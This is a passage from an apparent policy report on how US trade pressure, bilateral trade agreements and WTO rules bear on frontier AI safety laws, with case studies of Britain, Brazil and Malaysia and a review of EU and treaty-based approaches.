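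These reports are the best evidence in any of the four cases that American policy affected a frontier safety law. People close to the decision said at the time that it had, and the bill concerned the kind of testing that frontier safety rules require. But the sources were anonymous, and they did not describe an American demand to drop the bill or a threat to raise tariffs over it. A government can want to please an ally, or to attract its companies, without facing a trade threat. Ministers also had a domestic reason for delay. Musicians, authors and many members of the House of Lords were fighting the government over the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and ministers could expect the same fight over any AI bill.

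In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the British and American governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The non-binding memorandum commits both sides to AI policies that favour innovation, and provides for the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart to cooperate on measuring and testing models. It does not forbid a British law on frontier AI, but a minister might have hesitated to announce one soon after American companies had promised billions of pounds of investment alongside the deal.

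Washington suspended work on the deal in December 2025. Press reports attributed this to wider trade disputes, including Britain's digital services tax and its food standards. Britain had held off on passing an AI law, but this did not protect it from pressure on other subjects. As of early December 2026, it still does not appear to have passed a frontier AI law, so testing remains voluntary.

### Two bills in Brazil

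Brazil is the most useful case for comparison because its congress was considering two digital bills while the United States was investigating the country. On 15 July 2025, USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into digital trade and payments, tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation.

| | AI bill (PL 2338/2023) | Digital markets bill (PL 4675/2025) |
|---|---|---|
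| Main subject | Risky uses of AI, with some duties on general-purpose models | Competition between large online platforms |
| Before the investigation | Passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Not yet introduced |
| During it | Lower house postponed the vote in June and July 2026 | Sent to Congress in September 2025; fast-tracked in March 2026 |
| Early December 2026 | Still before the lower house | Passed by the lower house on 3 December; now before the Senate |

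American opponents concentrated on the digital markets bill. The Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives wrote to Brazil's finance ministry that the bill would mainly apply to American platforms. In March 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) called the bill discriminatory and attacked the decision to fast-track it. If American pressure had decided what happened to the two bills, the digital markets bill should have been the one to stall.

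The investigation ended in tariffs. On 1 June, USTR (2026) found Brazil's practices unreasonable in all six areas. The digital findings concerned Brazilian court orders that made American social media companies remove political posts and suspend accounts, and policies favouring Brazil's own payment system. USTR's summary mentions neither bill. Brazil's government contested the case in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), and a year of negotiations failed. A 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July, with exemptions for coffee, beef and some orange products, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026).

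The lower house passed the digital markets bill less than five months later, by 311 votes to 160. The count comes from *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regulação econômica para big techs no Brasil* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. The bill lets Brazil's competition authority, Cade, impose special duties on companies with yearly revenue above 5 billion reais in Brazil and 50 billion worldwide. These duties could apply to Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026), and also to Mercado Livre, Latin America's largest online marketplace.

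The rapporteur, Aliel Machado, softened the bill. The text now says that Cade cannot order platforms to moderate content or restrict free expression, sets stricter criteria for choosing companies, and limits their duties to services that Cade names in its decision. The first change addresses American officials' most frequent complaint, which is about censorship. But Brazil's opposition parties had made the same complaint, and Machado needed votes from the centre. The house also rejected amendments that would have weakened the bill much more, including one that would have required a final conviction before Cade could designate a company and another that would have given Congress the final decision, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

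The simple model of threats helps explain why Brazil went ahead. Its finance ministry estimates that the bill would bring benefits of 15.3 to 50.6 billion reais (about $2.7 to $8.9 billion) a year. The ministry helped write the bill, so the estimate may be too high, but it suggests that the government valued the bill highly. The United States had also imposed its tariff by December. Dropping the bill would not have fixed any of the practices in USTR's summary, so Brazil had little reason to expect relief for doing so. Brazil could still face a new tariff if the Senate approves the bill.

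Brazilian politicians gave domestic reasons for delaying the AI bill. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of the lower house, said the text was unfinished and needed agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). By October legislators had attached 37 other proposals to the bill (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). Motta may also have worried privately about Washington, but he let the house vote on a different bill that Washington disliked more.

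The government backed the digital markets bill as an economic priority, and the competition authority would apply it to companies that many Brazilians use every day. The AI bill is complicated, and fewer voters would notice if it failed. The comparison therefore shows that American opposition was not enough to stop a bill with strong support, but it doesn't show what would happen to a frontier safety bill with little support.

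### Laws that governments never proposed

Trade pressure would be most effective, and hardest to detect, if it led a ministry not to draft a law at all. The closest known example is Britain, where outsiders know that a bill is missing only because the Labour government had publicly promised one.

Governments can also word a law differently to avoid a trade dispute. Nguyen and Luck say that South Korea framed its platform bill around fairness to merchants partly to avoid a confrontation with Washington over a law resembling the EU's Digital Markets Act. The United States objected to the bill anyway. A government might similarly raise a threshold or narrow the definition of risk in an AI law, and the change would look like an ordinary drafting choice.

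Documents are the most promising source of evidence. When a ministry drafts a law, the trade ministry usually comments on it, and those comments may become public through a freedom of information request, a parliamentary inquiry or a leak. Leaked letters revealed the American pressure behind Colombia's retreat on a cancer drug in 2016. Former officials may also speak more freely. Companies sometimes complain to USTR about drafts they have seen in consultations, so their submissions could reveal a plan that the government never announced.

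Statistics would help less, but a researcher could count new proposals for frontier safety laws before and after February 2025 and check whether they fell most in countries that depend heavily on exports to the United States. They could also compare these with proposals for AI laws that the US government doesn't object to, such as rules against sexual deepfakes. If both kinds fell equally, American pressure probably wasn't the cause.

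Deterrence is hard to detect because few countries propose AI safety laws even without trade pressure. Suppose 30 exposed countries each have a 10% chance of proposing one over two years. Without deterrence, the expected number of proposals is three, but there is an 18% chance of one or none. If pressure halves each country's chance to 5%, the chance of one or none rises to 55%. A researcher who found a single proposal could not say with confidence whether pressure had suppressed others. The fall in new digital taxes that Global Trade Alert found is easier to interpret because many more governments were considering those taxes.

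### Where pressure may have increased support

Threats can also make a regulation more popular, since its supporters can present it as defending national independence. In Brazil, President Lula's approval rose in polls after Trump announced a 50% tariff in July 2025, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Lula sent the digital markets bill to Congress two months later. The tariff alone does not explain the December 2026 vote, however, because the government had consulted on the policy long before the tariff, and 160 members voted against the bill.

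In Europe, Šefčovič answered the American demand by defending rules that Europeans had adopted democratically. The EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, officials in Brussels hope Trump will be easier to persuade after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to recur.

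The incidents explain this renewed interest better than anger at American threats does, because they gave European officials a concrete harm to point to. They also make the AI Act's safety duties easier to defend than in 2025, when opponents could describe the danger as hypothetical. If the Commission now fines an American developer over one of these incidents and Trump responds with a tariff, European governments will have to decide how much economic harm they will accept to keep those duties.

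## Trade agreement clauses that can limit AI oversight

The United States has also written limits on digital regulation into trade agreements, as it did with TRIPS-plus rules on patents. The main texts of its recent agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia and El Salvador do not mention AI, but some of their commitments are broad enough to apply to a law requiring developers to show their models to a regulator. Older treaties and WTO rules set further limits.

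### What the new agreements require

Governments negotiated the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade under American tariffs or the threat of them. CSIS describes the digital clauses as nearly identical, but their wording varies. The table compares the main texts published in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026) and *El Salvador* (2026).

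| Subject | Malaysia | Indonesia | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | None that discriminate against US companies | Same | Same |
| Digital services | No measures that discriminate against US services; a footnote affirms Malaysia's right to regulate | Same, without the footnote | Same, without the footnote |
| New digital trade deals with other countries | Must consult the US first if a deal "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" | Must "communicate with" the US first, on the same condition | No such clause among the digital rules |
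| Forced access to technology or source code | Banned, with an exception for regulators and several others | Banned, with exceptions for regulators and government purchases | Banned, with an exception for regulators |
| Notice needed to leave | 180 days | 30 days | 90 days |

The tax clause does not affect safety rules. KPMG (2025) noted that Malaysia and Cambodia had not enacted a digital services tax, so they mainly gave up the option of adopting one later. The duty not to discriminate against American digital services matters more, because a model sold online is probably such a service. The tax clause covers discrimination "in law or in fact", while the services clause bans "measures that discriminate". Malaysia could argue that the drafters deliberately left laws that treat everyone alike but affect Americans more out of the services clause. Washington could reply that trade lawyers usually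 read a plain ban on discrimination as covering discrimination both in law and in fact.

Malaysia's footnote affirms its "right to regulate in the public interest", but it is attached only to the services clause, not the source code clause. CSIS, which found the footnote in no other agreement, suspects that the United States tightened its language in later talks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Cambodia signed without the footnote on the same day as Malaysia. Indonesia won different concessions, with Washington agreeing to drop articles on nuclear reactors, the South China Sea and border security, according to the Indonesian Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

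The duty to consult before signing a digital trade deal does not give Washington a veto, but if Malaysia or Indonesia signs a free trade or preferential economic agreement that threatens essential US interests, the United States may terminate its agreement with that country and restore the tariff it announced in April 2025. A treaty purely about AI safety would probably not count as either kind of agreement, though a trade deal with the EU that included AI rules might. The Supreme Court has since ruled out the emergency powers used for the April 2025 tariffs, so Washington would need another legal basis to restore them.

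Other clauses could affect an AI law less directly. All three countries promise to draft regulations transparently and with public participation, which would give American companies early notice of a bill. Malaysia and Indonesia must also admit American goods that meet US or international standards without further conformity assessment (tests or certificates showing that a product meets the rules). A robot running a frontier model could meet every US product standard even if nobody had tested the model for severe risks.

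A trade agreement's annexes can go further than its main text. In The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026), Indonesian associations and experts warned that the pact with the US restricts Indonesia's rules on publishers' rights and data. Their complaints concern media and data policy, but they show how much a government can give up in a deal presented mainly as tariff relief.

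Unlike CAFTA-DR, none of the three main texts sets up an independent panel to decide disputes. A government that believes its partner has broken a promise may act under its domestic law, and must consult first only "when practicable". The agreements also leave the United States free to impose new tariffs over unfair trade practices or national security, even on a country that keeps every promise.

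### Which agreements are in force

USTR's *Presidential Tariff Actions* lists ten signed agreements. Each enters into force only after both governments complete their domestic procedures and notify each other.

| Partner | Signed | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 26 October 2025 | Not in force in early 2026; tariff talks continuing in November |
| Cambodia | 26 October 2025 | Not in force in early 2026 |
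| El Salvador | 29 January 2026 | Not in force in early 2026 |
| Guatemala | 30 January 2026 | Awaiting an approval in July 2026 |
| Argentina | 5 February 2026 | Rewritten; awaiting ratification in October 2026 |
| Bangladesh | 9 February 2026 | Signed; entry into force not confirmed |
| Taiwan | 12 February 2026 | Signed; entry into force not confirmed |
| Indonesia | 19 February 2026 | Not in force in early 2026 |
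| Ecuador | 13 March 2026 | Signed; entry into force not confirmed |
| Jordan | 21 July 2026 | Signed; entry into force not confirmed |

In February 2026 the Supreme Court upset the bargain by striking down the tariffs that partners had made concessions to reduce. Washington pressed Argentina in August to ratify its agreement (Silva, 2026, *Washington Presses Argentina to Ratify the US Trade Agreement*). By October the two sides had revised the deal because of the ruling, and Argentina's Congress still had to vote (The Rio Times, 2026, *Argentina Trade Deal Gets a US Rewrite*). Guatemala expected its pact to take effect when the temporary American surcharge ended in late July (Lopez, 2026, *Guatemala's US Trade Deal Hangs on a July Tariff Deadline*). On 24 July, *Luego de decisión sobre aranceles, Guatemala debe acelerar aplicación del Acuerdo* (Smith, 2026) reported that the pact still lacked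 an approval.

New tariffs have since restored Washington's bargaining power. Jordan's agreement gave it a 10% rate instead of the 12.5% that some countries face over forced labour, according to International Trade Insights' *Reciprocal Trade Agreement*. Malaysia plans to negotiate into the first quarter of 2027 to keep its total tariff at or below the agreed 19%, according to Winarno's *Malaysia teruskan rundingan, pertahan tarif AS tidak lebih 19 peratus* (2026). Cambodia faces a proposed tariff of up to 18%, which could rise if talks go badly, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026).

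Thailand may be next to sign. In the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026), issued on 17 November, the two leaders announced that they had substantially concluded negotiations. Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026) notes that the statement gives no tariff rates, product list or effective date.

### Source code clauses

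Source code consists of the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Software companies fear that a government might demand their source code as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to a local rival. Since the mid-2010s, several trade agreements have restricted such demands.

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has been in force since July 2020. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) includes the 11 countries that remained after the United States left in 2017, and Britain, which joined later.

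| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Reciprocal trade agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government may not demand | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it | Source code of mass-market software | A particular technology, production process, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" |
| When the ban applies | As a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Same | As a condition of doing business |
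| Access for regulators | Allowed for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | No such exception | Same as the USMCA, for source code and algorithms only |
| Other exceptions | Government procurement | Critical infrastructure; commercial contracts; changes needed to comply with the law; patent matters | Vary; Malaysia's resemble the CPTPP's and add financial safety |
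| Who is bound | All three countries | All members | The partner, but not the United States |

Unlike the CPTPP, the USMCA protects algorithms as well as code. It describes an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. But it lets regulators see code for a specific purpose if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The CPTPP has no such provision, so a member that wanted routine access to the code of mass-market software would have to rely on the treaty's general or security exceptions.

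In the newer agreements, the ban covers any "particular technology" and "other proprietary knowledge", but the regulator's exception covers only source code and algorithms. Under a literal reading, a regulator could demand a program's source code during an investigation but not confidential test results about the same program. The drafters probably did not intend this.

### Why Washington withdrew similar proposals in 2023

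The United States was for years one of the main supporters of such clauses. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew its support for proposals on source code, cross-border data flows and data storage in WTO talks on electronic commerce. According to CSIS, the administration wanted to avoid constraining domestic regulation. Congress was then debating how to regulate AI and large platforms, and USTR argued that the proposals might prejudge that debate.

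Business groups objected, as did Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade. Wyden warned that China would benefit if Washington stopped leading on digital rules. The administration's concern was reasonable, but a clause with a good exception for regulators would have addressed much of it. The USMCA, which bound the United States whatever happened at the WTO, already had such an exception.

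The other negotiators finished an agreement in 2024 without a source code clause, and 67 WTO members now participate. They have not been able to add it to the WTO's rulebook because doing so requires consensus. Switzerland began public consultations on joining in October 2026, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*. The United States, which is not a participant, told other members in July that the pact is "not a WTO agreement", as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports. The dispute concerns the pact's legal status and its use of WTO staff, not source code.

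The Trump administration now pursues source code protection through bilateral deals. The clauses bind only its partners, so they do not limit what Congress or a state legislature may require of developers in the United States. The Biden administration had worried about such limits, which the clauses still impose on partner countries.

### How WTO law judges a regulation

WTO rules differ for goods and services. An AI model that customers use online is most likely a service, governed by the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), while a robot or phone containing a model is a good. An AI law that covers both could be subject to both sets of rules.

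National treatment is the duty to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones. For services, it applies only in sectors that a government has listed in its commitments. Many governments wrote these lists in the 1990s, so a panel would have to decide whether a chatbot belongs under an old heading such as data processing. It would then compare "like" services and ask whether the law shifts the conditions of competition in favour of local suppliers, which a law can do without mentioning nationality. The most-favoured-nation rule also applies to services.

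For goods, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers mandatory product standards and testing. It forbids discrimination and standards that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety. In 2012 Indonesia won a case under this agreement against an American ban on flavoured cigarettes. The ban covered clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, which were mostly American. Both kinds appealed to young smokers, so the WTO's judges did not accept health as the reason for treating them differently.

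A government that breaches a rule may still have a defence. The GATS general exceptions allow measures necessary to maintain public order, to protect human life or health, or to enforce certain other laws. To judge necessity, a panel weighs how important the law's aim is, how much the law contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. The panel then asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The government must also apply its law without arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

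The United States failed that last test in 2005, after Antigua complained about the American ban on online gambling. The appeals body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. But American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that foreign companies could do the same.

The security exception gives a government more discretion over what it considers necessary, but only in listed circumstances, which include measures relating to nuclear materials and measures taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself, a position that would make it awkward for the United States to challenge another country's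 security claim.

### Testing a hypothetical law

Suppose Malaysia required every developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to give a regulator its safety test results and access to the model before release. The rule would cover six American companies and two Chinese ones. Another 34 American companies and ten Malaysian ones sell smaller models in Malaysia. The company numbers are invented.

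The United States could point out that 75% of the covered companies are American and none is Malaysian. Malaysia could reply that 34 of the 40 American suppliers, or 85%, face no new obligation. A WTO panel would look beyond the nationalities of the covered companies. If it considered large and small models to be "like services", it would compare the treatment of American suppliers as a group with that of Malaysian suppliers as a group. It could find discrimination in effect, because the burden falls on six American suppliers and no Malaysian ones.

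Malaysia's best answer would be that the models are not alike. In a 2001 case about France's ban on asbestos, the WTO's appeals body held that a product's health risks can help distinguish it from safer substitutes. Malaysia could argue that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon differs from a small customer service bot. The argument would work only if training computation indicates danger reasonably well. If a Malaysian developer had an equally dangerous model just below the threshold, the law would start to resemble the American exemption for menthol cigarettes.

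A panel would look more closely at the law's purpose when considering the exceptions. Malaysia could invoke the protection of human life, using evidence that covered models have dangerous abilities and that testing before release would catch some of them. The United States might propose a less restrictive alternative, such as accepting a report the developer had already filed in California. Malaysia would then have to explain what its own tests add. Malaysia would also weaken its case if it accepted British test results but refused equivalent American ones.

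The WTO security exception would be a weaker defence than the health exception, because the law would apply permanently in peacetime. A rule limited to nuclear weapons might qualify under the wording on nuclear materials, but a general rule on cyberattacks or loss of control probably would not. If Malaysia also required tests for imported robots that run such models, it would have to defend those tests under the TBT agreement.

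The source code clauses may not cover an AI model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine what the model does. Programmers write the model's fairly small amount of code but do not write the weights, so on an ordinary reading the weights are not source code. They also do not easily fit the phrase "algorithm expressed in that source code", because the code describes the steps of the calculation and the weights are numbers used in those steps. A developer could argue that the clauses exist to protect the valuable part of software, which in an AI model is mostly the weights. No trade tribunal seems to have decided the question.

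Malaysia might not need the weights. Its officials could test the model by sending it questions while it stayed on the developer's computers, without seeing the code or weights. If Canada passed the same law, this kind of access would probably comply with the USMCA, as would a demand for test results. If Canada wanted the code too, it could try to use the exception for a "specific" examination. Using the exception would be easier to defend if the regulator gave reasons for requesting each model's code than if the law automatically required code from every developer.

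Canada could also use wider exceptions. The USMCA applies the main GATS general exceptions to its digital chapter. Its security clause also allows measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, without limiting them to the circumstances listed in WTO rules. The CPTPP has similar exceptions. Its source code clause would not directly protect an American company, because the United States is not a member, but it might protect software owned by the company's subsidiary in a member country.

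Malaysia's bilateral agreement is more of a problem. Pre-release access could count as access to "a particular technology", and unpublished test results could count as "other proprietary knowledge", but the exception for regulators mentions neither. Malaysia could argue that because the agreement lets regulators inspect source code, one of a developer's most sensitive secrets, it should not be read as forbidding them to see test results. It could also argue that the clause is aimed at forced transfers of technology to competitors, and that regulators routinely receive confidential data about medicines.

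Malaysia has a stronger defence than Indonesia or El Salvador would, because its agreement recognises WTO members' rights to protect essential security and pursue "other public policy objectives". The main texts of Indonesia's and El Salvador's agreements have no equivalent clause, so those governments could not be sure that their WTO exceptions also applied under the agreements.

### Trade secrets and audits

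The software industry supports these clauses because code is expensive to write and cheap to copy. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, welcomed the Indonesian agreement partly because it protects source code, and argued that the digital clauses would let companies invest in Indonesia with more confidence. The fear of forced transfers has some basis, since the United States spent years fighting China over such demands.

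There is also a safety reason to limit access to the weights of frontier models. Someone who steals the weights can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards. Each additional copy adds risk. In a hypothetical case where 20 regulators each held a copy, and each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18%. Regulators can avoid most of this risk by testing the model on the developer's own computers.

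The opposing argument is that auditors cannot find problems they are not allowed to look for. An exception for specific investigations works well after an accident, when the regulator knows which model to examine, but it is less clearly suited to routine checks before release, when nobody yet suspects a problem. Testing a model from outside may also miss dangerous behaviour that appears only under rare conditions and that examining the model's internal workings might reveal.

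The exception also lets a regulator obtain code but does not clearly cover private auditors. If a partner country copied Illinois's rule on yearly independent audits, an American developer could object under that country's agreement with the United States to giving an auditor confidential technical material. The developer could not raise this objection in Illinois, because the agreement's source code clause does not bind the United States.

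A treaty could address both arguments by forbidding governments from passing code or weights to competitors and requiring secure handling, while still allowing safety tests before release. The USMCA comes fairly close to this. The newer agreements fall short because they greatly expanded the list of protected secrets without expanding the regulator's exception to match.

### Legal risk and deterrence

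Until an agreement enters into force, its clauses do not legally bind the partner. Under customary international law, a country that has signed a treaty not yet in force should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but an AI testing law would hardly defeat the purpose of a whole trade agreement. Malaysia's legal risk therefore appears small for now.

Once the agreement is in force, no neutral judge would decide whether the law breaches it. USTR could call the law a breach and use Section 301. That statute lets USTR choose whether to retaliate against an unreasonable foreign practice, but generally requires it to act when a country violates a trade agreement, with some exceptions. A breach would thus make the threat of tariffs more credible.

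A WTO complaint would go to an independent panel, but the losing side could block a final ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. A Malaysian minister would probably worry more about an American tariff than about losing a WTO case.

Vague wording can therefore stop a law that is probably legal. In the earlier example, the government dropped the law once the chance of a tariff exceeded about 22%. Suppose a promise not to "discriminate" raises that chance from 15% to 25%, because it gives Washington new grounds to complain. The government would then drop the law even if its lawyers were confident of winning before a neutral panel.

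But vague wording also gives the partner country some freedom to regulate. CSIS calls the wording on discrimination deliberately vague and asks whether a future US administration would enforce it. Malaysia could pass a testing law, call it public interest regulation and leave Washington to decide whether a dispute was worth pursuing. It could also ask for a clarification first, since either side may request reasonable changes to the agreement and the other must consider them in good faith. One sentence allowing confidential safety tests before release would remove most of the doubt, though asking for it would alert Washington to the planned law.

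## Making market access depend on AI safety rules

A government with a large market can also spread its safety rules abroad. In the mildest form, it applies one law to every product sold in its territory, and foreign companies either obey it or stay away. The EU already does this with AI. In a stronger form, the government restricts trade with countries that it judges to lack an adequate law of their own. No government seems to do this with AI, but some have done it with airlines, shrimp and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

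### How the EU's law reaches foreign developers

The EU AI Act binds any provider whose models or systems reach users in the EU, as Nagrath points out, so an American developer cannot avoid it by having no European office. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, adds that the Act can apply even if people in the EU use only a system's output. For example, it could cover a Canadian company that ranks job applicants for a French employer on computers in Toronto.

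These rules put pressure on companies but require nothing of their governments. US developers can sell in Europe even if the United States has no federal AI law. The Act also excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions in other countries' AI rules.

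The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad without a threat. It has two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several. In the de jure form, foreign legislatures copy the law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* attributes both to the size of the EU's market and its reputation as a regulator. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* puts that market at 450 million consumers.

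### Whether companies follow the Act elsewhere

The broadest recent evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on 2,973 companies. Only 13% have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those mention the AI Act. Of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. That is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, and about 34 of them are American.

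Hajdari says the companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the same article explains that it applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. Many of the 96 probably cite the Act because they sell there. The survey also came before the EU postponed its high-risk rules, so some companies may have been preparing for the original deadline.

The survey provides little evidence about frontier developers, because most large companies use AI but don't train frontier models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models provides better evidence. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of it to keep their access to the European market. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. But these companies have legal duties in the EU anyway, so signing the code mostly shows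 how they plan to comply there. It would be stronger evidence of a Brussels effect if a developer carried out the EU's risk assessments on a model it did not intend to release in Europe.

Safety assessments should spread more easily than most regulatory requirements, because a developer that trains one model for the whole world can test it once and use the results wherever it sells the model. However, California also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. If an American company now publishes more about its safety work, the cause could be California's law as easily as EU rules.

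Companies can also change a product only for Europe or withhold it from Europe. Some American firms did the former in response to earlier EU digital laws. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models under a licence that gave no rights to companies and individuals based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. Meta had earlier blamed the unpredictability of European regulation for a similar decision.

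Withholding a dangerous model from the European market would not protect Europeans much. Someone in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital's computers, and European rules would not require the developer to test it first.

### Whether governments copy the Act

Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes copying by foreign legislatures from the Act's own reach, and gives Chile as an example of copying. But CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that the Act has inspired few copies, with Canada and Brazil coming closest among major economies. Canada's bill later died when its parliament was suspended in January 2025 before an election, and Brazil's is still waiting for a vote in the lower house.

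Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk, as the EU's does. But a country can borrow these categories without adopting the EU's duties on frontier models. New York and Illinois have copied California's law more closely, and South Korea chose California's threshold over the EU's.

CEPA suggests that one highly publicized failure could lead governments to use the EU's AI Act as a template. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was arguably such a failure, but few legislatures could have written and passed a law in the five months since. For now, the Act clearly affects foreign companies that sell in Europe but has only a weak effect on other countries' frontier safety laws.

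### Certifying countries instead of products

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national rules may not protect even the country that adopts them, because AI products and the effects of accidents cross borders. The EU cannot order tests on a model that a foreign company uses only internally. To prevent an accident with that model, it would need the developer's government to act.

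US aviation regulation ties market access to safety oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign government supervises its airlines properly, rather than rating each airline. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, which barred Mexican airlines from adding new flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in September 2023. The restriction gave Mexican airlines a strong reason, which AI developers rarely have, to lobby for better supervision of themselves.

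Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a similar system for AI. It would work in five steps:

1. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards, working with national regulators.
2. Each country would write the standards into its own law and supervise its own developers.
3. The organisation would audit countries, checking both their laws and their ability to enforce them, and certify those that passed.
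4. Certified countries would refuse imports of AI products from uncertified ones. They could also withhold AI chips and other inputs.
5. After a transition period, a country might have to impose these restrictions itself to keep its certificate.

Under the fifth step, a government that failed to punish a violator would lose its own certificate. This addresses a common weakness of international agreements, in which each government would rather leave punishment to others because it hurts the country that imposes it. Trager and colleagues say that governments would then have to organise collectively to avoid enforcement. They also admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one large market could lead to a chain of others.

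Trager and colleagues give an example of a national system with three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for the company and another for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, and they expect it to change as algorithms improve.

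Inspectors might steal commercial or military secrets, or a rival government might recruit them. The proposal reduces these risks by having national regulators inspect developers while the international body mainly inspects the regulators. But the international body would still need to know a lot about frontier models to write useful standards, and Trager and colleagues concede that countries may refuse to share some of that knowledge.

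Trager and colleagues support their case with results from aviation and finance. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments created an international aviation body, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and navigation must explain much of this fall. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That figure mostly measures whether countries have the required laws and institutions, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. Blacklists may therefore be good at getting countries to pass laws, as the American lists were for copyright, but the compliance figures don't show that enforcement has improved.

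### A treaty with the power to pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that acts more directly on models. Models trained with more than a set amount of computation would need audits of their abilities, their security and their developers' management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. The treaty is "conditional" because the institutes could pause development only if the audits found unacceptable risks.

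Trager and colleagues' proposal leaves out military AI because they expect agreement on it to be slower, while Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include it. Scholefield and colleagues treat trade restrictions as one of several possible incentives, along with joint research and a share of the benefits for countries without leading developers. They cite research by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that trade and finance treaties had done better. This is only weak evidence for enforcing AI safety rules through trade, since governments may comply with trade treaties simply because they want the trade.

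A treaty would need one threshold, but the proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some proposals would ban the largest models. One by Tolga Bilge would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, not far above the point where the EU's stricter duties begin. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and track AI chips, so it could cut off the supply of chips to a country that stayed outside.

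A halt would need much stronger penalties than a certification system. Joining a certification system requires a country to pay for a regulator and slow some releases, whereas accepting a halt means giving up further progress in what may be its most valuable industry. A country would accept large trade losses before doing that.

### How penalties on outsiders keep a club together

A country that skips safety rules saves money and still benefits if other countries prevent accidents. Economists call this free-riding. A trade club tries to stop it by giving members better access to one another's markets than outsiders get.

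Suppose the world has ten equally large countries. Membership costs each country $1.8 billion a year, after subtracting the benefit of safer AI at home. Each member restricts trade with every outsider, which costs each outsider $0.5 billion a year per member. For simplicity, assume the restrictions cost the members nothing.

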